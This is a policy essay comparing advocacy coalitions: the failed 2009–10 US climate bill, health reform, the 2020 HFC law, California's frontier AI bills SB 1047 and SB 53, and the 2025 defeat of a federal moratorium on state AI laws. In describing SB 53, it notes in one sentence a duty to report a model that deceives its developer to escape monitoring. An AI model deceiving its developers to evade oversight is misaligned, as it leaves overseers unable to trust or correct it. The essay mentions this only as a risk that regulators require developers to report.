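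The campaign had plenty of money. *The Too Polite Revolution*, by the journalists Bartosiewicz and Miley (2013), is Skocpol's source for foundation spending. It found that foundations had committed over $1.1 billion across five years to ClimateWorks, which funds climate work worldwide. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection had $80–100 million a year. Clean Energy Works spent about $50 million on advertising while the Senate was considering the bill, and reportedly had some 200 organisers in 28 states. Much of this money went to other climate work, so the exact amount that supporters spent on the bill is unknown. Skocpol believes their opponents spent far more.

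Little of the advertising explained the bill. Clean Energy Works promised "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security". In a May 2009 Rasmussen poll, only 24% of people said they understood what cap and trade meant. Opponents called the bill "cap and tax" and warned that it would cost a family up to $3,100 a year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the cost at $80 to $111 per household, according to the energy policy institute EESI (2009). But the bill's supporters had no specific benefit to set against even the EPA's lower figure.

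The bargain worked in the House, which passed Henry Waxman and Ed Markey's bill by 219 votes to 212 on June 26, 2009. The bill aimed to cut emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below it by 2050 (League of Conservation Voters, *Climate Change and Clean Energy*). USCAP (2009) told the two congressmen that their bill "broadly embraces" its own approach. Eight Republicans voted for the bill and 44 Democrats voted against it (ProPublica, *House Vote 477*), so it would have failed if four of those Republicans had switched sides. Most of the eight were moderates in competitive districts, according to the elections blog Swing State Project, and they may have had their own reasons for voting yes.

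Passing a climate bill was always going to be harder in the Senate than in the House. Earlier cap-and-trade bills had won 43 Senate votes in 2003, 38 in 2005 and 48 in 2008, well short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. During 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, began confronting Democrats at public meetings and threatening Republicans who compromised with them. John McCain, who had sponsored the first two of those bills, faced a primary challenge from a right-wing radio host in 2010 and did not help with the new one. Mike Castle, one of the eight House Republicans who had voted for the House bill, lost a Senate primary that year to a Tea Party candidate.

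The Senate negotiators kept adding concessions. They were willing to remove the EPA's existing power to regulate greenhouse gases, a concession much like preempting state AI laws in exchange for a federal one. The Sierra Club, Greenpeace and other groups outside USCAP were furious. In April 2010 an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, which made it harder to offer oil-state senators anything for their votes. The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on the bill in July.

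### The health campaign

After President Clinton's health plan collapsed in Congress in 1994, most Democratic experts and interest groups gradually settled on a single approach. The government would regulate private insurers, subsidise people who could not afford cover, require everyone to have it, and expand the public programme for the poor. Reformers therefore had a proposal ready before what Kingdon calls a policy window opened.

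This approach offered industry some benefits. Insurers liked the requirement that everyone buy coverage, and hospitals and manufacturers could expect more paying patients. By June 2009, industry groups had signed a letter nominally supporting reform and offering some voluntary savings, according to a timeline by Skocpol and Jacobs.

Climate reformers had no equivalent of Health Care for America Now (HCAN), the health reform coalition that unions, community organisers and online activists launched in July 2008, before the election. The historian Benjamin Soskis reports in *The Impact of Philanthropy on the Passage of the Affordable Care Act* that HCAN raised more than $47 million. The foundation Atlantic Philanthropies gave $26.5 million of this, and member organisations contributed about $9 million. Atlantic is incorporated in Bermuda, which let it pay for lobbying that American law stops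 most foundations from funding.

To join HCAN's steering committee, an organisation had to assign two staff members and provide resources worth at least half a million dollars, including $100,000 in cash, though HCAN reduced the cash requirement for some smaller groups. Every member also signed a statement of principles. An evaluation that Atlantic commissioned found that people mentioned these principles most often when explaining why the coalition had held together. The principles gave groups with a history of mistrust something specific to agree on, much as Stix and Maas recommend.

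HCAN spent more than $17 million on field work and passed 90% of it to existing groups in the states. The groups signed contracts to deliver set numbers of phone calls, meetings with politicians and press events. Marc Stier, who ran the Pennsylvania campaign, thought the contracts tempted everyone to exaggerate what they had done. HCAN also spent almost $20 million on advertising, which achieved little overall, according to the evaluation.

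The climate groups sent organisers to swing states, but HCAN worked in the districts of nearly all congressional Democrats, including those who already supported reform. It also attacked the insurance companies while other reformers were negotiating with them. The White House disliked this at first but later criticised the insurers too. While still negotiating, the five largest for-profit insurers sent $86.2 million through their trade group to the US Chamber of Commerce in August 2009 for a campaign against the bill. HCAN could respond by criticising them more loudly, but USCAP's environmental members could not attack their own partners in this way.

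HCAN's distinctive demand was the "public option", a government insurance plan that people could choose over a private one. The House included it in its bill for a time, but Max Baucus, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, never accepted it. In January 2010, the Republican Scott Brown won a special election in Massachusetts, and the Democrats lost their 60th Senate vote. HCAN stopped insisting on the public option and kept pressing House Democrats to pass the bill without it.

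Leicht predicts that a junior partner's clause gets cut in the final days, which describes the public option fairly well. But HCAN's members also wanted the rest of the law, because it was designed to extend insurance to more than 30 million people. An AI safety group that lost its section of a child safety bill would have much less reason to keep campaigning for the rest.

### Skocpol's explanation and its critics

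Skocpol argues that USCAP misunderstood the Republican Party. By 2009 Republican members of Congress feared conservative activists and donors more than they feared disappointing corporate executives, so companies could not win their votes. She thinks that only organised pressure from voters in many states could have moved Congress, and that climate campaigners had no network to apply it. A supportive reply, Grist's *Harvard professor has it right*, conceded that the national environmental groups had "no real ground game". The groups did have paid organisers, but Skocpol describes them as people flown in to stage media events.

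She wants campaigners to choose a policy that gives potential allies a reason to join. Her example is "cap and dividend", in which the government charges for carbon and returns most of the money to citizens in equal payments. A 2009 bill by Senators Maria Cantwell and Susan Collins would have paid a family of four about $1,100 a year. Unions, churches and pensioners' groups might campaign for that, but they had little interest in how many free allowances a power company received. No movement campaigned for the bill in 2009, so the idea remains untested.

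One rival explanation for the climate bill's failure is the recession. Skocpol answers that the recession hit both campaigns, yet health reform passed. This answer isn't entirely convincing, because the recession affected the two bills differently. Health reformers could tell people who feared losing their jobs that they would still be able to get insurance, while climate campaigners were asking the same people to accept higher energy prices.

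Leaders of the large environmental groups blamed Obama's decision to put health reform before climate. The Carbon Tax Center's *Cap and trade post mortems overlook fatal flaw of hide the price* (2013) mentions complaints from Fred Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund and Dan Lashof of NRDC that this had doomed their bill. Skocpol points out that the climate bill moved faster than the health bill in 2009 and that Obama helped find the last House votes for it. When climate campaigners asked the White House to do more in the Senate, Obama's chief of staff told them to get him some Republicans. Still, Democrats had 60 Senate votes only until Brown's victory, and they used that time to pass health reform. But so many Democrats from coal states opposed the climate bill that it probably would have failed even if it had gone first.

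The Senate's rules are a bigger problem for Skocpol's comparison. The health bill had passed the Senate on Christmas Eve 2009, with the votes of 58 Democrats and two independents and no Republicans. After Brown's election, the House could accept the Senate's bill, and both chambers could then amend it under the simple-majority budget procedure. HCAN therefore had to help keep wavering Democrats supporting a nearly finished bill. A climate version of HCAN would have had to find 60 senators for a bill that had never come close to 60 votes.

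Joe Romm, who wrote about climate for a Democratic think tank, insisted that 51 senators supported the climate bill and that Obama could have forced Congress to use the simple-majority procedure. Skocpol replied in Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate* that there was no evidence for this. In April 2009, more than two dozen Democrats had voted with Republicans to rule out that procedure for climate legislation. She thinks pressure from voters in their states could eventually change such senators' minds, which is plausible but would have taken longer than the time available.

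David Roberts, a journalist at Grist, agreed with Skocpol that the Republicans' move to the right had doomed the bargain with business, but he was much less sure about the comparison with HCAN. In *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight*, he also warned against learning too much from one defeat. He thought that the bill would have passed if the Senate had had no filibuster or the recession had come at another time, and that people would now be praising USCAP's strategy. Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund also suggested that a good plan can fail through poor execution. Skocpol considers this view of 2010 dangerous because it encourages campaigners to try the same plan again.

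Other critics named different causes. The Carbon Tax Center blamed the policy itself, which was designed to hide its price on carbon. Legal Planet's *The future of climate politics (Pt. 1)* (2013) argued that Republicans needed a political reason to support some kind of carbon policy, and that Democrats had been less united on climate than on health. The votes support the second point. Health reform was an old Democratic goal that the party could pass alone, but climate campaigners needed a bipartisan coalition because Democrats were divided by region.

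HCAN's contribution is also hard to measure. Soskis interviewed 36 people, and although many were sure that outside campaigning had been essential, few could name anything that would have turned out differently without a particular group. People who had worked on the bill in Washington, especially in the Senate, dismissed HCAN's efforts when Skocpol and Jacobs interviewed them. Skocpol thinks they were wrong, and that HCAN mattered most among House Democrats. Atlantic's evaluation drew on campaign documents and nearly 70 interviews, according to the foundation's summary of Cramer and Novick's *Executive Summary of Findings and Lessons from the HCAN Campaign*, so it too depended heavily on what participants believed. HCAN probably helped save the health bill in early 2010, but it seems unlikely that a similar alliance could have rescued the climate bill.

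### The refrigerants law of 2020

Ten years later, environmental groups and industry tried another private bargain on greenhouse gases, and this one became law. The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are used as coolants in refrigerators and air conditioners. Some HFCs warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The law cuts their production and use by 85% by 2036, according to Scientific American's *Congress Passes Major Climate Legislation in Year-End Omnibus*.

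Senators John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, and Tom Carper, a Delaware Democrat, wrote the Senate bill. By March 2020 it had 32 cosponsors, 16 from each party, and its supporters ranged from the US Chamber of Commerce to NRDC, according to NRDC's *Bipartisan HFC Phasedown Bill Introduced in U.S. Senate*. The Chamber had earlier taken the insurers' $86.2 million to fight health reform.

Companies supported the bill because they expected to make money from it. In September 2020 a coalition letter published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020) predicted that the phasedown would increase American manufacturers' share of the world market for heating and cooling equipment by 25%. Bloomberg Law's *Hydrofluorocarbons legislation would be a climate win now*, which favoured the bill, forecast 33,000 new manufacturing jobs and $12.5 billion in investment. These are supporters' estimates, but they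 explain why the companies had little reason to undermine the deal. By contrast, many of USCAP's corporate members in 2009 had mainly wanted to minimise the harm to them from any carbon law.

Even with this support, the bill took almost three years. Early in 2020, a dispute over it held up a larger energy package. John Barrasso, the Wyoming Republican who chaired the Senate's environment committee, reached an agreement with Carper and Kennedy that September. The equipment makers' association AHRI (2020) described the changes as generally minor and said most of them addressed the concerns of smaller users of HFCs. The final text prevented states from adding new rules on certain uses for at least five years if substitutes were not widely available. Congress then attached the measure to its year-end spending bill, so it did not need a separate Senate vote.

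The AIM Act is a good example of what a focused ask can achieve. Its supporters had a specific text, sponsors in both parties and a must-pass bill to attach it to, and they secured agreement by accepting limited preemption. They did not need a mass movement. The act's passage also suggests that USCAP's problem wasn't simply that it had bargained with business.

But refrigerants were a much easier subject than carbon dioxide. Phasing out HFCs did not threaten coal towns or visibly raise petrol prices, and few voters had heard of the chemicals. Environmental groups also didn't have to abandon any major ally to get the law, so their success is weak evidence about what advocates lose by breaking up a coalition. An AI safety group would find that success harder to repeat if its demand, such as outside audits or limits on chip sales, cost companies money and gave them nothing to sell in return.

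## California's frontier AI bills, 2024–2025

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, got a frontier AI safety bill through California's legislature in 2024 and another in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, and signed the second, SB 53. The Senate's final vote was 29–9 on SB 1047 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a press release from Wiener's office) and 29–8 on SB 53 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*). Senate support was nearly the same for both bills, so it doesn't explain why Newsom signed the second after vetoing the first.

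### The two texts

SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. The state attorney general could have held a developer liable if a model under its direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

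SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its plan for handling catastrophic risks, called a frontier AI framework, and the developer faces a fine if it breaks that plan. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. The bill gives the state no say over whether a model is safe enough to release. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) described this as "a very light-touch approach".

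| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with over 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Those training models with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Required, with reasonable measures to prevent critical harm | Required and public, but the developer sets its own standards |
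| Shutdown capability | Required | Dropped |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Required | Dropped |
| Checks by data centres on customers training large models | Required | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours (June 2024 draft) | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, for employees who work on safety risks |
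| New state regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Largest fine on a developer | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
| Public computing cluster | Planning group | Planning group |

SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to $10 million for the cheapest model it covered, ten times SB 53's limit. But SB 1047's fines depended on actual harm or an imminent threat, whereas a developer can be fined under SB 53 simply for failing to publish a document or report an incident.

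Wiener started over with two parts of the old bill, whistleblower protection and public computing, rather than steadily cutting it down. The Senate passed that version 37–0 in May 2025. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) still listed the bill under those subjects, although Wiener was already adding rules on safety plans and incident reports. In early September he cut these back to satisfy opponents. He removed a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030, lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers. He also agreed to bar cities and counties from writing their own frontier AI rules, a local form of preemption.

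Leicht predicts that coalitions lose safety clauses because their larger members won't defend them. In California, safety groups led the coalition and still lost the audit requirement.

The main benefit for other allies was CalCompute, a public computing cluster intended for universities, startups and researchers who can't afford the machines that large AI companies use. Both bills included it. Under SB 53, the cluster should go to the University of California if possible, and labour organisations get three of the 14 seats on its planning group. The university and several unions supported the bill. The concession was cheap, though, because SB 53 only sets up the planning group, and only once the legislature provides the money. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) reported an official estimate of $2.5 million for this work.

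### Supporters and opponents

In California, advocacy groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they help write it and campaign for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047. The last two also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project.

In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed 39 supporters of SB 1047. Most were AI safety groups, small technology companies or investors. The only union was SEIU California, which represents service employees. The Verge reported that Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed the bill later that summer. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the world's most cited AI researchers, did too.

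By September 2025 the alliance behind SB 53 had become more varied, although it was asking for less than before. The bill's supporters included California's main federation of unions, the ironworkers, Common Sense Media and at least four other groups representing children or parents. SAG-AFTRA was not listed as a supporter. The new members did not add their own main demands to the bill. Common Sense Media, for instance, was pursuing its child safety bill, AB 1064, separately.

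Most of the AI industry fought SB 1047. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported letters opposing it from OpenAI, Google and Meta. According to LAist, Google warned that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places for AI. In an exchange reported by Fortune (2024), OpenAI argued that companies would leave the state and that Congress should write the rules. Wiener called the claim about companies leaving a "tired argument", because the bill covered any company that served Californians, wherever it was based.

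The bill also divided Wiener's party. Eight Democratic members of Congress asked Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". AI researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California also wrote against it, according to CalChamber (2024), the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce.

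Anthropic took a position in between. Fortune reported that it suggested amendments to SB 1047 and became more supportive after Wiener adopted several. Even then, it wrote to Newsom only that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" and that it was not certain of this. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, dismissed the letter as "hedged". A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 without expressing that uncertainty.

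The committee's list of opponents shrank from 21 organisations in June 2024 to nine in September 2025, and four of the nine were willing to drop their opposition in return for amendments. In CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), the Chamber and other trade groups wrote that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair SB 1047. The following year the Chamber and two technology associations thanked Wiener for his amendments and asked for more, including 60 days to correct a mistake before paying a fine. OpenAI, Google and Meta were not among the nine, but this means little because they had not been on the June 2024 list either, having sent their letters separately.

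### Why Newsom signed the second bill

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto do not explain his later signature very well. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The blog thezvi criticised this second objection, arguing that a state has no good way to enforce limits on how people use a dangerous model once a company has built it.

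Both of Newsom's objections apply to SB 53. Its revenue threshold spares small companies from most duties even if they train very powerful models. This was the trade groups' first complaint about the bill in 2025. Its duties also don't depend on how people use a model. In Newsom's defence, the wrong threshold does less damage in a law that requires companies to publish documents than in one that bans some models from release.

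SB 53 probably succeeded in large part because it demanded less. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalise what the company and several competitors were already doing, and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. This suggests that Anthropic changed its position mostly because the text had changed, so its shift shouldn't count as a separate explanation for the bill's success.

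Describing a bill as modest was not enough to convince developers. Senator Scott Wiener called SB 1047 a "light touch, commonsense measure" in 2024, saying it would turn companies' existing promises into law, and his office made much the same argument for SB 53 in 2025. The AI Now Institute also thought SB 1047 was narrow. Developers disagreed, and they had reason to, because the bill could have stopped them from releasing a finished product, a far heavier burden than publishing a safety plan.

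A second explanation is the expert report Newsom commissioned after the veto. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, led the report. In June 2025 they recommended more openness about risks, a system for reporting incidents and stronger whistleblower protection. SB 53's sponsors sent legislators a letter matching the bill to the report almost point by point. Newsom had said in his veto message that he wanted regulation based on evidence, so the report allowed him to sign a bill without admitting the veto was a mistake.

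But the report had also emphasised independent evaluation of developers' safety practices, and Wiener still removed the audits from the bill. The report may explain why Newsom was willing to sign a frontier safety bill at all, but industry's objections had more to do with why the final one was so light.

Federal policy had also changed. In 2024 Newsom could point to the federal AI Safety Institute, which was preparing guidance on national security risks. President Trump then repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI, and Congress tried and failed to suspend state AI laws, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes. When Newsom signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states and stressed the absence of a federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. He could have made that argument a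 year earlier, since he had already accepted in his veto message that California might need to act alone if Congress did nothing, but the federal changes made it more urgent.

The growth of the alliance seems less important than any of this. Unions, Hollywood actors and famous scientists had asked Newsom to sign SB 1047, and Wiener's office had cited polls showing overwhelming public support, but Newsom vetoed it. The additional unions and parents' groups may have made SB 53 safer to sign, but they joined a bill that Newsom's experts had largely outlined.

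### The case that SB 53 asks too little

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, cites xAI, the AI developer that Musk founded, as an example of how little a company can do and still comply. xAI's framework describes its safety practices only briefly and in general terms. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) writes that California has no realistic way to make the company provide as much detail as its competitors do. Penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks may even encourage them to be vague, since vague commitments are harder to break.

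SB 53's reporting rules also have gaps. Under the June 2024 draft of SB 1047, a developer had to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if the theft increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a developer has to report a theft only if it results in death or injury, when the warning may come too late to be useful. The rule on deception by a model is stricter. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring if this substantially raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt.

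Bullock nevertheless thinks California was right to start with light rules. One reason, given in Anthropic's letter, is that without such rules, competition could tempt companies to publish less about their safety work. That is a fair argument about companies that already publish a lot, but it doesn't apply much to xAI, and a legal duty matters most for companies that would not act voluntarily.

Other parts of SB 53 do not depend on the quality of a company's framework. Large developers must send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including models the public may never see. The law also protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, even if their employer has broken no law. Bullock considers this kind of protection crucial because legal AI development could still threaten public safety.

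### New York, Illinois and the federal drafts

A modest law might also make it easier for other legislatures to pass a stronger one. New York is only weak evidence for this, because its legislature passed the RAISE Act before California finished with SB 53. The New York bill gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Bullock says New York's final transparency provisions are substantially identical to California's. But New York also gave its Department of Financial Services some power to write more detailed rules, which the department could in theory use against bare frameworks. Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could push Californian software companies very far.

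Illinois provides better evidence. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act of 2026 has much the same transparency rules and adds the outside audits that Wiener had given up less than a year earlier. The audits may be weak. Each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, so auditors could compete to be the least demanding. The act says auditors must be competent and follow generally accepted standards, but it does not explicitly authorise any agency to define these requirements. Bullock thinks the provisions are well designed and that the problem is Illinois's limited capacity to run such a complicated system.

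SB 53 has also influenced Congress, where a 2026 draft copied some of its transparency provisions almost word for word and added audits under a federal regulator. The California law gave the drafters a ready text, but Bullock traces much of Washington's new interest to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The draft's Democratic negotiator said the announcement had persuaded her to support the draft.

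## The defeat of a federal ban on state AI laws, 2025

While Wiener was rebuilding his bill in the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress were trying to stop states from enforcing such laws. They wanted a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, and the White House and several of the largest technology companies supported them. The House passed the moratorium in May as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Its supporters tried to revive it through the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. An unusually varied alliance fought both attempts, and no broad coalition in AI policy has had a clearer success.

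### From the House to the Senate

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, first proposed the moratorium in 2024, according to AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*. Supporters argued that AI companies should not have to follow 50 sets of rules while Congress worked out one. House Republicans put the idea into the One Big Beautiful Bill, the tax and spending package at the centre of President Trump's agenda. With a few exceptions, the moratorium would have barred states and cities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI, even one already in force. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that it would have blocked, from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption*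 (2025).

The moratorium would have blocked state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) compares it with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services but left alone the many state laws on airport zoning, liability for damaged luggage, and pilots' licences. The only bans Bullock could find that were nearly as broad as the moratorium came with an elaborate federal system of regulation, such as the one for medical devices.

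Putting the moratorium in the budget bill let Republicans avoid the Senate's 60-vote rule, because the bill needed only a simple majority. It also helped the moratorium escape notice. The bill passed the House by a single vote after little public discussion of the moratorium, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* describes how Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted in June that she had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it. Greene promised to vote no if it was still there when the bill came back from the Senate, and the House margin was so small that leaders had to take her seriously.

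The budget procedure's Byrd rule lets senators strike out provisions that have little to do with the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition for states to receive a share of $500 million in new grants for AI and broadband. The Senate parliamentarian, who interprets the chamber's rules, let a narrower version stay in the bill.

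But the change gave opponents a new argument, which was that a state could lose its share of the whole $42 billion federal broadband programme. That might matter to a Republican senator who had no opinion about AI but cared about rural internet connections. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) judged that Cruz's solution had backfired.

### Many objections to one measure

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, opposed him throughout. The moratorium's opponents had different reasons, as reflected in the title of a Senate Commerce Committee list of quotations from this period, *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. The research group Data & Society wanted states to be able to regulate the algorithms that landlords use to set rents. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, worried about pornographic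 deepfakes. The Teamsters union called the moratorium a disaster for working people. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought AI was advancing too fast to rule out state action for a decade without a federal plan.

State officials wanted to protect laws they had already passed. In a letter, 40 attorneys general said the moratorium would affect hundreds of existing and pending laws, and 260 state legislators signed another letter, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. In late June, 17 Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove the provision, although they supported the rest of the bill and Trump's goal of American dominance in AI. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that her legislature had just passed protections for children and would not meet again for two years, so it could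 not replace any law that Congress suspended. Some evangelicals objected on religious grounds, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, because they believe God gave humans a special place and that nothing should supersede them.

The moratorium was so broad that almost every one of these groups stood to lose a state law it supported. Republican governors and unions want very different things from state government, but that did not matter as long as every group was asking Congress to delete the same short provision.

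AI safety groups mostly used their allies' arguments. Encode, which had sponsored both of Wiener's bills, warned Congress about deepfake pornography and scams against older people. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a commentary written just after the vote, noted that hardly anyone had mentioned catastrophic risk in public. It considered this reasonable because opponents of a bad bill can raise every objection to it, including ones that aren't their main concern, but it argued that supporters of a good bill have to make the case for its real purpose. One reader instead thought the episode showed the value of adding whatever other groups want until the coalition is big enough. The moratorium fight can't settle this disagreement, because nobody in the alliance had to put another member's demand into a bill.

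### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's loudest Republican critic. She wanted to protect the ELVIS Act, a 2024 Tennessee law against using AI to copy musicians' voices and likenesses, and she had spent years promoting a federal bill, the Kids Online Safety Act. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz announced a deal. The ban would last five years instead of ten and exempt state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that Blackburn also hoped Cruz would help her children's bill through his committee.

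The exemptions came with the condition that an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. At 9:55 that night, the Institute for Law & AI published an analysis of the new text in *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025). Arnold and Bullock thought a court would probably find the ELVIS Act's burden on AI disproportionate, because the act applies almost entirely to AI companies. The placement of a comma suggested that the condition covered every item on the list of exempt laws, though someone could argue that it covered only the last, the common law. Even if a court disagreed, companies could sue states over the question. Blackburn had probably failed to protect the laws she was negotiating for.

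Supporters read the clause differently. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued that the moratorium already exempted general laws, such as those on consumer protection and civil rights, and that the deal only named more examples.

On Monday, advocacy groups sent the institute's analysis to Senate leaders. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* collected their statements. A coalition of over 130 organisations pointed out that states had written many of these laws specifically for AI, so the laws "burden AI systems by design". Common Sense Media complained that the senators had negotiated without consulting it. The dockworkers' union ILWU said the deal would still block every state from protecting workers against automation. The Writers Guild of America East gave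 out the Senate's telephone number.

Populist conservatives also campaigned against the compromise. At 8 a.m. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer with contacts in the White House, called Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser who hosts the podcast *War Room*. Davis told him the compromise was worse than the original, and they spent much of the day attacking it on air. Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 listeners contacted their senators 9,000 times. Bannon promised Blackburn his audience's support if she withdrew from the deal, and Davis urged Trump's staff to keep the president quiet. Blackburn withdrew that evening and filed an amendment with Cantwell to delete the moratorium. Supporters of the moratorium hoped Trump would endorse the deal at about 1 a.m., but he said nothing, and the Senate voted at around 4 a.m.

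The exemptions therefore failed to split the alliance, but this is not strong evidence that its members were loyal to each other. Child safety groups and artists turned down an offer that probably would not have protected them, and Cruz had less than a day to correct the wording. Members without an exemption, such as the dockworkers and the National Conference of State Legislatures, had no reason to stop opposing the ban.

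Blackburn's behaviour is less encouraging for AI safety groups. She accepted a five-year ban when she thought children and musicians were safe from it, and changed her mind after learning that they might not be. Transformer therefore saw the vote as a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety, and guessed that a ban limited to laws like SB 1047 would have passed. Cruz came close to a majority with two badly drafted exemptions, so a sponsor who drafted them properly could probably have done better.

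### How much the alliance achieved

The result was much closer than it looks from the final tally. Neil Chilson, an AI policy analyst who explained the vote afterwards, said Republican leaders had arranged for everyone to support the amendment so that the party could reunite before voting on the whole bill. He called it "a really close win" for the moratorium's opponents. Cruz voted to remove his own provision. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had played little part in the dispute, voted against the amendment.

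The numbers support Chilson. An amendment fails on a tie, so in a Senate with 53 Republicans, opponents needed all 47 Democrats and four Republicans. Before Blackburn's deal with Cruz, the Texas Tribune (2025) had named four strong Republican opponents: Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. If all four would have voted for an amendment, the moratorium was already one vote short, and the deal saved it for about a day. By Nguyen's count, which leaves out Johnson, the Senate was tied until Susan Collins of Maine joined the amendment. On either count, one or two senators decided the outcome.

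The margin was so small that several people can plausibly claim to have made the difference. Bannon and Davis immediately claimed credit, and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, told Nguyen that their account was basically right. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. Blackburn (2025), in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, attributed the result to the risks to children, artists and conservatives, and mentioned the letters from governors and attorneys general. Transformer gave much of the credit to Encode, the Institute for Law & AI, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards. These accounts are compatible, because the lawyers gave Blackburn a respectable reason to abandon the deal and Bannon made doing so politically safer.

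The coalition's broad membership helped mainly because it included Republicans. Democrats would have voted against the moratorium anyway, and under the budget procedure their votes alone could not stop it. An alliance of unions, civil rights groups and Democratic legislators would have lost. Republican governors and conservative broadcasters could give a few Republican senators political cover to oppose their own leaders, which AI safety groups could not have done by themselves. Republicans were also divided before anyone organised them. Thierer told the AP that hostility within the party towards large technology companies had decided the outcome.

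Senate procedure also mattered. The broadband grants were in the text only because of the Byrd rule. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report by the Center for American Progress, concluded that the moratorium failed because of poor drafting and the budget rules, and that many senators still liked the idea. This liberal think tank opposed the moratorium, so it had no obvious reason to play down the public's resistance.

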